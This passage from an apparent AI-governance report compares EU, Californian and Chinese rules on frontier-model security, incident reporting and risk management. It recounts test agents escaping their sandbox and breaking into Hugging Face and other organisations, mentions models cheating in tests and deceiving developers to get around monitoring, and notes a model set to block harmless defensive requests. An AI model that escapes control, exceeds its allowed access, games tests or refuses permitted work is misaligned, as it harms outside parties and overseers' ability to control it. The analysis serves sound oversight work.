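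The public warnings were confusing. On 2 December the NSA called for immediate encryption upgrades, but the same day it joined two other government offices in denying any "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the problem was, while Bitcoin plunged.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier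 than they had intended. They do not mention a pause, and argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

A pause in research would help if adversaries were most likely to learn of weaknesses by stealing the work, because there would be less to steal. But they seem more likely to find weaknesses with their own models, since the weaknesses are in the mathematics, where anybody can look for them, and two companies found some independently. In that case, a pause would only delay defenders. The companies announced that the weaknesses exist but hid the methods, which gave everyone a reason to upgrade without giving attackers instructions, though it also showed attackers that the search was worthwhile.

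### China's security standard

The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", and China's main standard for generative AI uses it mostly to mean control of content. That standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Eight of the 31 risks it lists concern "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and harm to the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and most of the others concern commercial misconduct or violations of people's rights, including privacy.

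The standard turns these into numerical tests:

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | No fixed number | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
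| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Testers must update the question banks every month. They also need a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update every week.

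The last test in the table keeps developers from passing by training their models to refuse anything political. The bank it draws on includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The model may refuse only 15 of the 300, so it has to discuss these subjects acceptably.

A sample of 1,000 is large enough that a model giving acceptable answers 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of reaching the 90% pass mark. The choice of questions matters more than sampling error, because a model tested on easy questions will score well. The pass mark is also lower than the standard's political aims might suggest, since one answer in ten may still contain prohibited material. However, the pass mark applies to the model's raw output, and the standard also requires a service to screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering illegal content.

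The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is formally voluntary, as the "T" indicates, but much of its practical force comes from the filing system. Article 17 of the Interim Measures on generative AI requires a company offering a service that could shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The standard's introduction says that it supports this filing work, and a company that meets its numerical requirements can submit the results as evidence. Georgetown University's research centre CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business and Baidu helped draft the standard.

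The standard does include some security in the ordinary sense. Companies must check their models for hidden backdoors, audit their code and separate the computers used for training from those that serve users. But it has nothing like RAND's ranking of attackers, and none of its 31 risks specifically concerns cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model could pass every test in the table and still be vulnerable to theft by a foreign agency.

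China may broaden this approach. On 3 November 2026, its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. These standards could cover how developers store and test models before release, which the current standard addresses in little detail.

### When one kind of security undermines another

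Developers protect model weights by limiting how many people can access them, but outside testers need access too. A tester who can only send prompts sees how the model behaves with its safeguards on. Finding out what a thief could do with the model may require retraining it or examining its internal workings, and each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. Developers can reduce this risk by having testers work on the developer's premises, using the same restricted software as staff. RAND's SL3 itself calls for an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, but that team tests the defences around the model, not the model's abilities.

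Secrecy also makes the rules harder to check. SB 53 lets developers remove details from their published frameworks to protect cybersecurity. This is reasonable, because precise details of a developer's defences would help attackers, but it leaves the public least able to judge the framework's security measures. The problem is greater when the government keeps its own decisions secret. According to VandeHei, the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after reviews that it does not publicise, so other developers cannot learn what it considers too dangerous.

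China's control of content conflicts with its developers' habit of publishing model weights. A company can filter its own chatbot's output in China, but once it publishes the weights, users abroad can run the model without that filter and retrain it to discuss whatever the company taught it to avoid.

Denying access to models also hurts defenders, who look for the same flaws as attackers. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the two models set back the cyber capabilities of US allies. Anthropic's safeguards have a similar effect on a smaller scale, because the company deliberately set Fable to block some requests that are probably harmless, including routine defensive work.

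Restricting access to a model is justified when it can do something that attackers cannot get elsewhere. Defenders with early access can then repair their systems before criminals have the same tool, which was the purpose of releasing Mythos to selected organisations. The restriction is harder to justify when attackers already have an equivalent. The choice of partners matters as well. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos ran critical infrastructure in the United States, but hospitals in Poland and Ohio may depend on the same software, and criminals can attack either.

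## Systemic risk, catastrophic risk and reportable incidents

Risk rules deal only with severe harm, so legislators have to define it. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", while California, New York and Illinois use "catastrophic risk". The laws also define which incidents developers must report to the government. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing, and lawyers still disagree about whether any of these laws required a report.

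### What makes a harm severe enough

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models, but the definition sets no minimum number of victims.

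The California Legislature used numbers in SB 53. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. All the harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
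- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical", though the firm's summary lists fraud among the crimes, while California's definition mentions only theft by false pretense.

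| | Systemic risk (EU) | Catastrophic risk (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that count | Harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Death, serious injury, damage to property |
| Minimum size | No figure, but a significant impact on the EU market | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion |
| Must it be one incident? | No | Yes |
| Cause | The high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models | One of three listed kinds of conduct |

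If a political group used a model to send millions of voters personalised lies about where to vote, this could be a systemic risk in the EU because it affects fundamental rights and society as a whole. It would not be a catastrophic risk in California, because nobody dies and no property is damaged. If a chatbot encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves and 60 of them died over a year, the EU definition could cover this as a danger to public health. California's definition would exclude it because the deaths are separate incidents and none involves the listed conduct.

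The two approaches are closer in practice than their definitions suggest. The EU's Code of Practice names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's list covers the first three but not manipulation. The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks.

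A developer has to apply California's figures before anything has happened, and nobody can predict whether a cyberattack on a water company would injure 40 people or 60. The list of conduct is therefore a better guide to what a developer should prepare for than the casualty figure. For the $1 billion test, SB 53 counts intangible property, so destroyed records could qualify, but it does not mention lost income, which may be most of the cost when an attack closes a hospital for a week.

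### What California leaves out

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk from its definition of catastrophic risk. The most important exclusion covers information that a model gives out if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". A model that repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook does not make an attack much easier, because the attacker could have read the textbook. Without the exclusion, a developer would have to treat ordinary scientific knowledge as a catastrophic risk.

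The scope of the exclusion depends largely on what "substantially similar form" means. A would-be attacker may find every step of a process somewhere in the scientific literature but lack the skill to put the steps together and correct mistakes. A model that does this for the attacker provides something the literature does not, so the exclusion should not apply.

The public source must also be something "other than a foundation model". If other models counted, the first developer to release one that gave dangerous instructions would excuse every later developer. The drawback is that a developer remains responsible for information that anyone can already get from a free model. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but that would not bring Fable within this exclusion. The security rules in the Code of Practice take the opposite approach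 and exempt a model if a more capable one is already available for download.

The second exclusion covers lawful activity by the federal government, which a state has little power to regulate. The third covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it. For example, it protects the developer when an engineer's program sends a fatal instruction to a machine and the model only wrote the program's help page. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so this exclusion adds little beyond clarifying that a model's presence in a faulty system does not by itself meet that requirement.

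### Which incidents a developer must report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which all three define identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It can take four forms:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
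2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not count if the developer was running a test designed to produce that behaviour.

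Under the first, if a foreign spy copies the weights of a frontier model, the developer need not tell California unless somebody is hurt as a result.

The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents". The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
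- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident is reportable if it causes a single death or violates someone's rights, even if nobody is injured. Article 55 of the Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets deadlines that depend on the kind of harm.

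| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Deadlines for particular cases |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining or reasonably believing that an incident occurred | 24 hours for the same risk |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 24 hours for the same risk |
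| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 10 days for a death, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer determines, or reasonably believes, that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A developer therefore cannot postpone the deadline by delaying a formal finding. Illinois has a similar trigger and requires developers to report to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In California, reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. New York's regulator will publish annual reports starting in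 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Older laws already require many victims of cyberattacks to report them. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, important companies must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) notes that these duties are the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent. Unlike these laws, the AI Act requires a report from the company that made the model, which can explain why the model behaved as it did.

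### The break-ins of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into some of its computers. The company could not identify the model behind the attack. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that it had altered public models or datasets.

OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks, and had turned off some safety filters to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed test environment. Without instructions from anyone at OpenAI, they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for material that would help them with the test.

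Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Faegre Drinker. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic found in this review that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

### Applying California's definition

Nobody is known to have been killed or injured in the attack on Hugging Face. This rules out the first and third kinds of critical safety incident (misuse of weights and loss of control), because both require death or bodily injury.

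The second kind requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The agents' conduct matches two items on California's list, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. A report would have been compulsory if the same conduct had caused harm on that scale.

Only the fourth kind does not require harm, and Arnold and Llerena find each part of it uncertain. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every available means to finish the task, and the public accounts available in July did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the models would attack a real company.

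Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet, because an attack that did limited financial damage falls far short of a mass disaster. A reasonable counterargument is that the agents did two of the three things the statute associates with catastrophe, and did them to a real company. However, OpenAI ran the test because it already suspected its models were good at hacking, so it could say the incident revealed a risk without increasing it.

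California decided that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's wording supports that conclusion but does not require it. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) notes that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether SB 53 required a report of any of the past year's incidents. Anthropic's three breaches raise the same problem because, if nobody was hurt, they too would have to qualify as deception to be reportable. The identical definition in New York and Illinois would lead to the same arguments, but neither state's law was in force.

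California decided not to treat the attack as reportable, but other laws still applied, and the state has since sued OpenAI over it.

### Whether the models were large enough

SB 53 also requires reports only about models above its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and encourages them for smaller ones. Anthropic's McCandlish said the law didn't cover the attack because of this threshold, but California gave a different explanation.

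OpenAI had a duty to report the attack only if its models took more than 10^26 operations to train and the attack qualified as a critical safety incident. If the models took fewer operations, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if the agents had killed 100 people. Lowering the compute threshold would not have made the attack reportable, because on California's reading it was not a critical safety incident. Broadening the definition of an incident would not have helped either if the models were below the threshold.

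It does not seem to matter in California that one of the models was unreleased. SB 53's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use of a model, so the legislature evidently expected reports about models that the public had never used.

### Applying the EU's definition

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers that whether the attack was a serious incident under the AI Act will depend on its consequences. Nobody died, and the attack did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Hugging Face had to replace credentials and repair its systems, but this probably does not count as serious harm to property.

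The best argument for reporting the attack under the Act's definition is that it led to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so this could apply if the agents reached personal data about Europeans. When it disclosed the attack, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' or partners' data. Even if they had reached personal data, a regulator would have to identify which obligation somebody had broken, because the GDPR does not treat every successful attack as a violation by the victim.

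The Code of Practice fits the attack better. Its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches expressly covers cyberattacks, whether or not anyone was injured. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. A signatory does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which describes the Commission's reporting template.

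A later incident shows that the definition still leaves much open. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and the company filed an EU incident report, although the agents had stolen nothing and nobody had demonstrated measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in an unintended way but causes no concrete damage.

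### Does the EU's research exemption apply?

The more fundamental dispute is whether the AI Act applied to OpenAI's test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model it had never released.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. He adds that Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. On this view, the Act has a structural gap, because developers necessarily run their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

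*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), by contrast, argues that the attack was reportable, though future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the attack to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models. This does not settle whether the law required disclosure, because a company may report as a precaution or to keep a regulator's goodwill.

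Four arguments could bring the attack within the Act:

- **One model was already in use.** If OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June counts as placing GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, the exemption for earlier testing no longer covers it. But the release may not have reached the EU, and the tested version had weaker safeguards.
- **Internal use may count as putting a model into service.** Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a developer deploys an AI system internally, or once somebody in the EU uses its output. If OpenAI's staff were already using the unreleased model for ordinary work, it was no longer only a test subject. Recital 97 offers some support, because it treats purely internal use as outside the market only if it does not affect people's rights.
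- **The test reached the real world.** Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The agents certainly acted in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to collect data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI never planned to test its models on Hugging Face.
- **OpenAI signed the Code.** The Code's commitment on serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development. But the Code is voluntary, so it can hardly create a legal duty where the Act does not apply.

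The wording of Article 2(8) favours OpenAI on the unreleased model, but the exemption's purpose does not. The exemption lets researchers experiment without the burdens of product law, on the assumption that an unreleased product cannot hurt the public. That assumption fails when the product can leave the laboratory by itself. EU courts give a lot of weight to a law's purpose, so a court might read the exemption as ending when a test affects outsiders, though none has yet done so.

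Whether the exemption could protect Anthropic depends on which models it was testing, because the exemption would not cover tests of a model the company was already selling in the EU. The Commission has asked both companies for information, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Küsters wants the Commission to settle this question through the Code or new guidance. Guidance would be quicker than a court ruling, but it could not override the Act.

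### How much developers should report

A narrow definition of a reportable incident is easier for companies to apply. They can usually tell whether somebody died, and they don't need lawyers to debate whether to report every strange result. The agency that receives the reports can also give each one proper attention. This matters in California, where the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which spends most of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes.

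A very broad definition could overwhelm it. AI models often cheat in tests, as the evaluation organisation METR found in work that Arnold and Llerena cite. Suppose that a law required a report whenever a model tried to get around a restriction, and that this happened in 1% of test runs. Anthropic's review of 141,000 runs would then have produced

0.01 × 141,000 = 1,410 reports

from one company, and the three breaches of outside organisations could easily have been lost among them. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report that Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, wrote with twelve colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the triage of incident information among the choices California has to make.

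The objection to a narrow definition is that it provides information too late. If an AI system injures 50 people in one incident, officials will hear about it from hospitals and the news long before the 15-day deadline. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should cover events likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures. The California Legislature gave a similar reason in its findings in SB 53, which describe reporting as a way to tell the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". Yet three of the four kinds of reportable incident require that someone has already been hurt or a disaster has already happened.

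SB 53's definition of a reportable incident does not give developers much certainty. Its only category for warning signs requires a developer to decide whether a model was being deceptive and whether this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. That may take a long investigation, but a report is supposed to help the government decide whether to start one. The EU's definition is broader but also uncertain, and DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised its many vague or undefined terms.

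Part of the problem is that California uses catastrophic risk to determine both which dangers developers must plan for and which incidents they must report. A high threshold makes sense for planning, because planning is expensive and no company can prepare for every possible injury. It is hard to justify such a high threshold for a report, which takes much less work and fits on one page. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

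The best solution is to require brief reports about a wide range of incidents and detailed ones about the most serious, as Arnold and Llerena suggest. They would also let companies combine minor incidents into periodic, anonymised reports. A useful trigger for an immediate notice would be a model gaining unauthorised access to any computer outside its test environment, whether or not this caused harm. Engineers can establish whether this happened, and the rule would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models at all four organisations without covering every case of cheating.

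A brief notice of the Hugging Face attack would not have told California how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen earlier warning signs, or how long the agents were active before anyone noticed. Arnold and Llerena therefore want agencies to have the power to investigate and to change the list of reportable incidents as they learn more. They also warn that if reporting depends on a company's own risk assessments, with no minimum standard for them, the company could avoid reporting by doing less assessment.

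Reporting deadlines create a similar incentive because they start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore never have to report. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face disclosed it. A duty to monitor tests might have helped in that case, but a shorter deadline would not have.

### The amendments since the attack

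OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

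Under OpenAI's definition, a serious incident would be anything a model does that could get around a third party's security and expose that party's confidential data. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" means that nobody would have to prove actual damage. But the definition fits that attack so closely that it would not cover a model that deceived its developer and stayed inside the company's systems, or agents that took over a public wiki containing nothing confidential. It also would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own model weights, since OpenAI is not a third party.

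Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also wants to amend it. In December, according to Lost Coast Outpost, he said more companies should have to write safety plans and report incidents. This change would help with capable models from smaller developers, but it would not by itself have made OpenAI report the attack, because OpenAI is already far above the revenue threshold and the state's objection concerned the incident itself.

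Pho reports that Wiener thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. That bill defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested and the theft of weights, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Developers would have had 72 hours to report. New York's original RAISE Act used similar wording. Under either bill, OpenAI could still have argued about whether the attack increased the risk, but nobody would have had to decide whether its agents were deceptive.

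Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which Wiener's comments partly echo, would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, so the bill would also require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents like it. Legislators can start advancing the bill when they return in January 2027.

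## Risk-management duties and the standards behind them

Risk-management duties require developers to look for severe risks and reduce them before something goes wrong, whereas incident reporting happens afterwards. The EU's Code of Practice sets out a detailed procedure for this, while California lets each large developer write its own procedure but legally requires the developer to follow it. Neither specifies how much risk is acceptable.

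### One risk through the EU's cycle

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers models with systemic risk. The Code's drafters expected this part to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Suppose one of these companies has signed the Code and wants to release a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

The company first considers five broad types of risk, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and identifies which could be systemic for this model. It must include biological weapons, because they fall under one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The company then writes scenarios for how the harm could happen. In one, a person with basic training in biology uses the model to produce a known pathogen. In another, which needs different tests, an expert uses the model to design a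 new pathogen.

To analyse the risk, the company gathers evidence from outside the model, such as research papers, past incidents and what competing models can do. It also tests the model. Specialists may try to get dangerous help from it, or the company may run an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it. The company then estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows it to use percentages or words such as "moderate" or "critical".

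Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For biological weapons it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for these weapons:

- **Tier 1:** the model offers little advantage over public sources, or gives experts minor help.
- **Tier 2:** the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
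- **Tier 3:** the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment.

The comparison with 2021 is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available at the time, including the previous year's chatbots, every new model would seem to add little.

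The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later or the safeguards fail. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

A model that reaches a high tier may still be acceptable if the safeguards are strong enough. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead until it has reduced that risk. To do this, it could filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen conversations, or limit access to vetted researchers. These safeguards have to withstand people who try to defeat them. The company then repeats the assessment with the safeguards in place.

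The company must give the EU's AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. It includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, to help officials interpret the scores. The public gets at most a summary of the report. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 working days for the full one.

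The cycle continues after release. The company monitors how people use the model and gives outside evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must reassess the risk if, for example, new tools make the model more capable. It normally updates the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

The Code therefore contains a rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous, but each company decides where that threshold lies. The company has to justify its decision to the AI Office, which is more than most developers had to do before.

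### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed it in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms whose models are unlikely to pose systemic risk, so the safety chapter probably does not apply to them. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

Anthropic said it was signing because the Code advances transparency, safety and accountability. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright provisions overreach and said other parts of the Code and the AI Act would harm innovation. xAI must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties and show in some other way that it does.

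Meta refused the Code altogether. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint that it goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention tiers, safety margins or a duty to stop. But a duty to mitigate would mean little if a developer could assess a risk as unacceptable and release the model anyway. The complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code must work out for itself what the Act's brief wording requires.

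### California makes developers keep their own rules

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally.

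Under SB 53, the company in the example could set its threshold for biological weapons at a model's ability to help a novice or at its ability to design a new pathogen. The law does not require a safety margin, and the company decides what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | The developer, but they must be measurable and it must justify them | The developer |
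| What if the risk is unacceptable? | The developer may not proceed | Whatever the developer's framework provides |
| Who sees the assessment? | The AI Office gets a detailed report; the public may get a summary | The public gets a summary by the time of release |
| What if the framework changes? | The AI Office gets the new version within five working days | The developer publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days |

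SB 53 also requires developers to send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they propose another reasonable schedule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring safety protocols before training began.

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity. California law now requires developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about their compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices, because they have most of the expertise, while letting governments verify the companies' claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

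The first public test of SB 53 involves OpenAI. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses the company of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI's framework sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also covers manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and gives no tiers. The company did not publish a tier for any of these risks when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

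OpenAI did publish results under its older Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the foundation of its approach. It rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. These results could reasonably count as the summary that SB 53 requires for that risk. They do less to meet the requirement for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, according to the Midas Project. OpenAI can reply that in its legal framework it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. If that defence succeeds, other developers will have good reason to put similar qualifications in their own frameworks.

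### When a company weakens its framework

Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework without state approval, but it must publish the change and the reasons for it.

Developers can also keep their most ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment in its voluntary policy.

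Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the new policy, published on 24 February 2026, turns some of the strongest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. These safeguards include protecting model weights against theft by states, and Anthropic no longer commits to adopting them on its own. Anthropic also removed a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining threshold for automated research applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

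Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This second argument applies equally to the EU's Code, under which a company that finds its model more dangerous has to do more work.

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They think a company should be honest about what it will not do, and point out that the old policy had an escape clause that applied if competitors did not adopt similar safeguards. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own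 commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its word.

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra approached the critical threshold for hacking. Some revision is necessary because tests and threats change, but a company's motive to relax a rule is strongest when the rule is about to put it at a disadvantage.

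The EU's Code offers better protection against this, because signatories must keep their frameworks at least at the "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. One company weakening its framework would not lower that standard. But if all the leading companies weakened theirs together, the AI Office might struggle to show that something better was feasible.

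### Who writes the standards

SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but does not require it to follow any particular one.

The main American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. To address the risk of biological weapons, for example, a developer might put someone in charge of it, describe how people could misuse the model, test the model, and act on the results. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is not a regulator.

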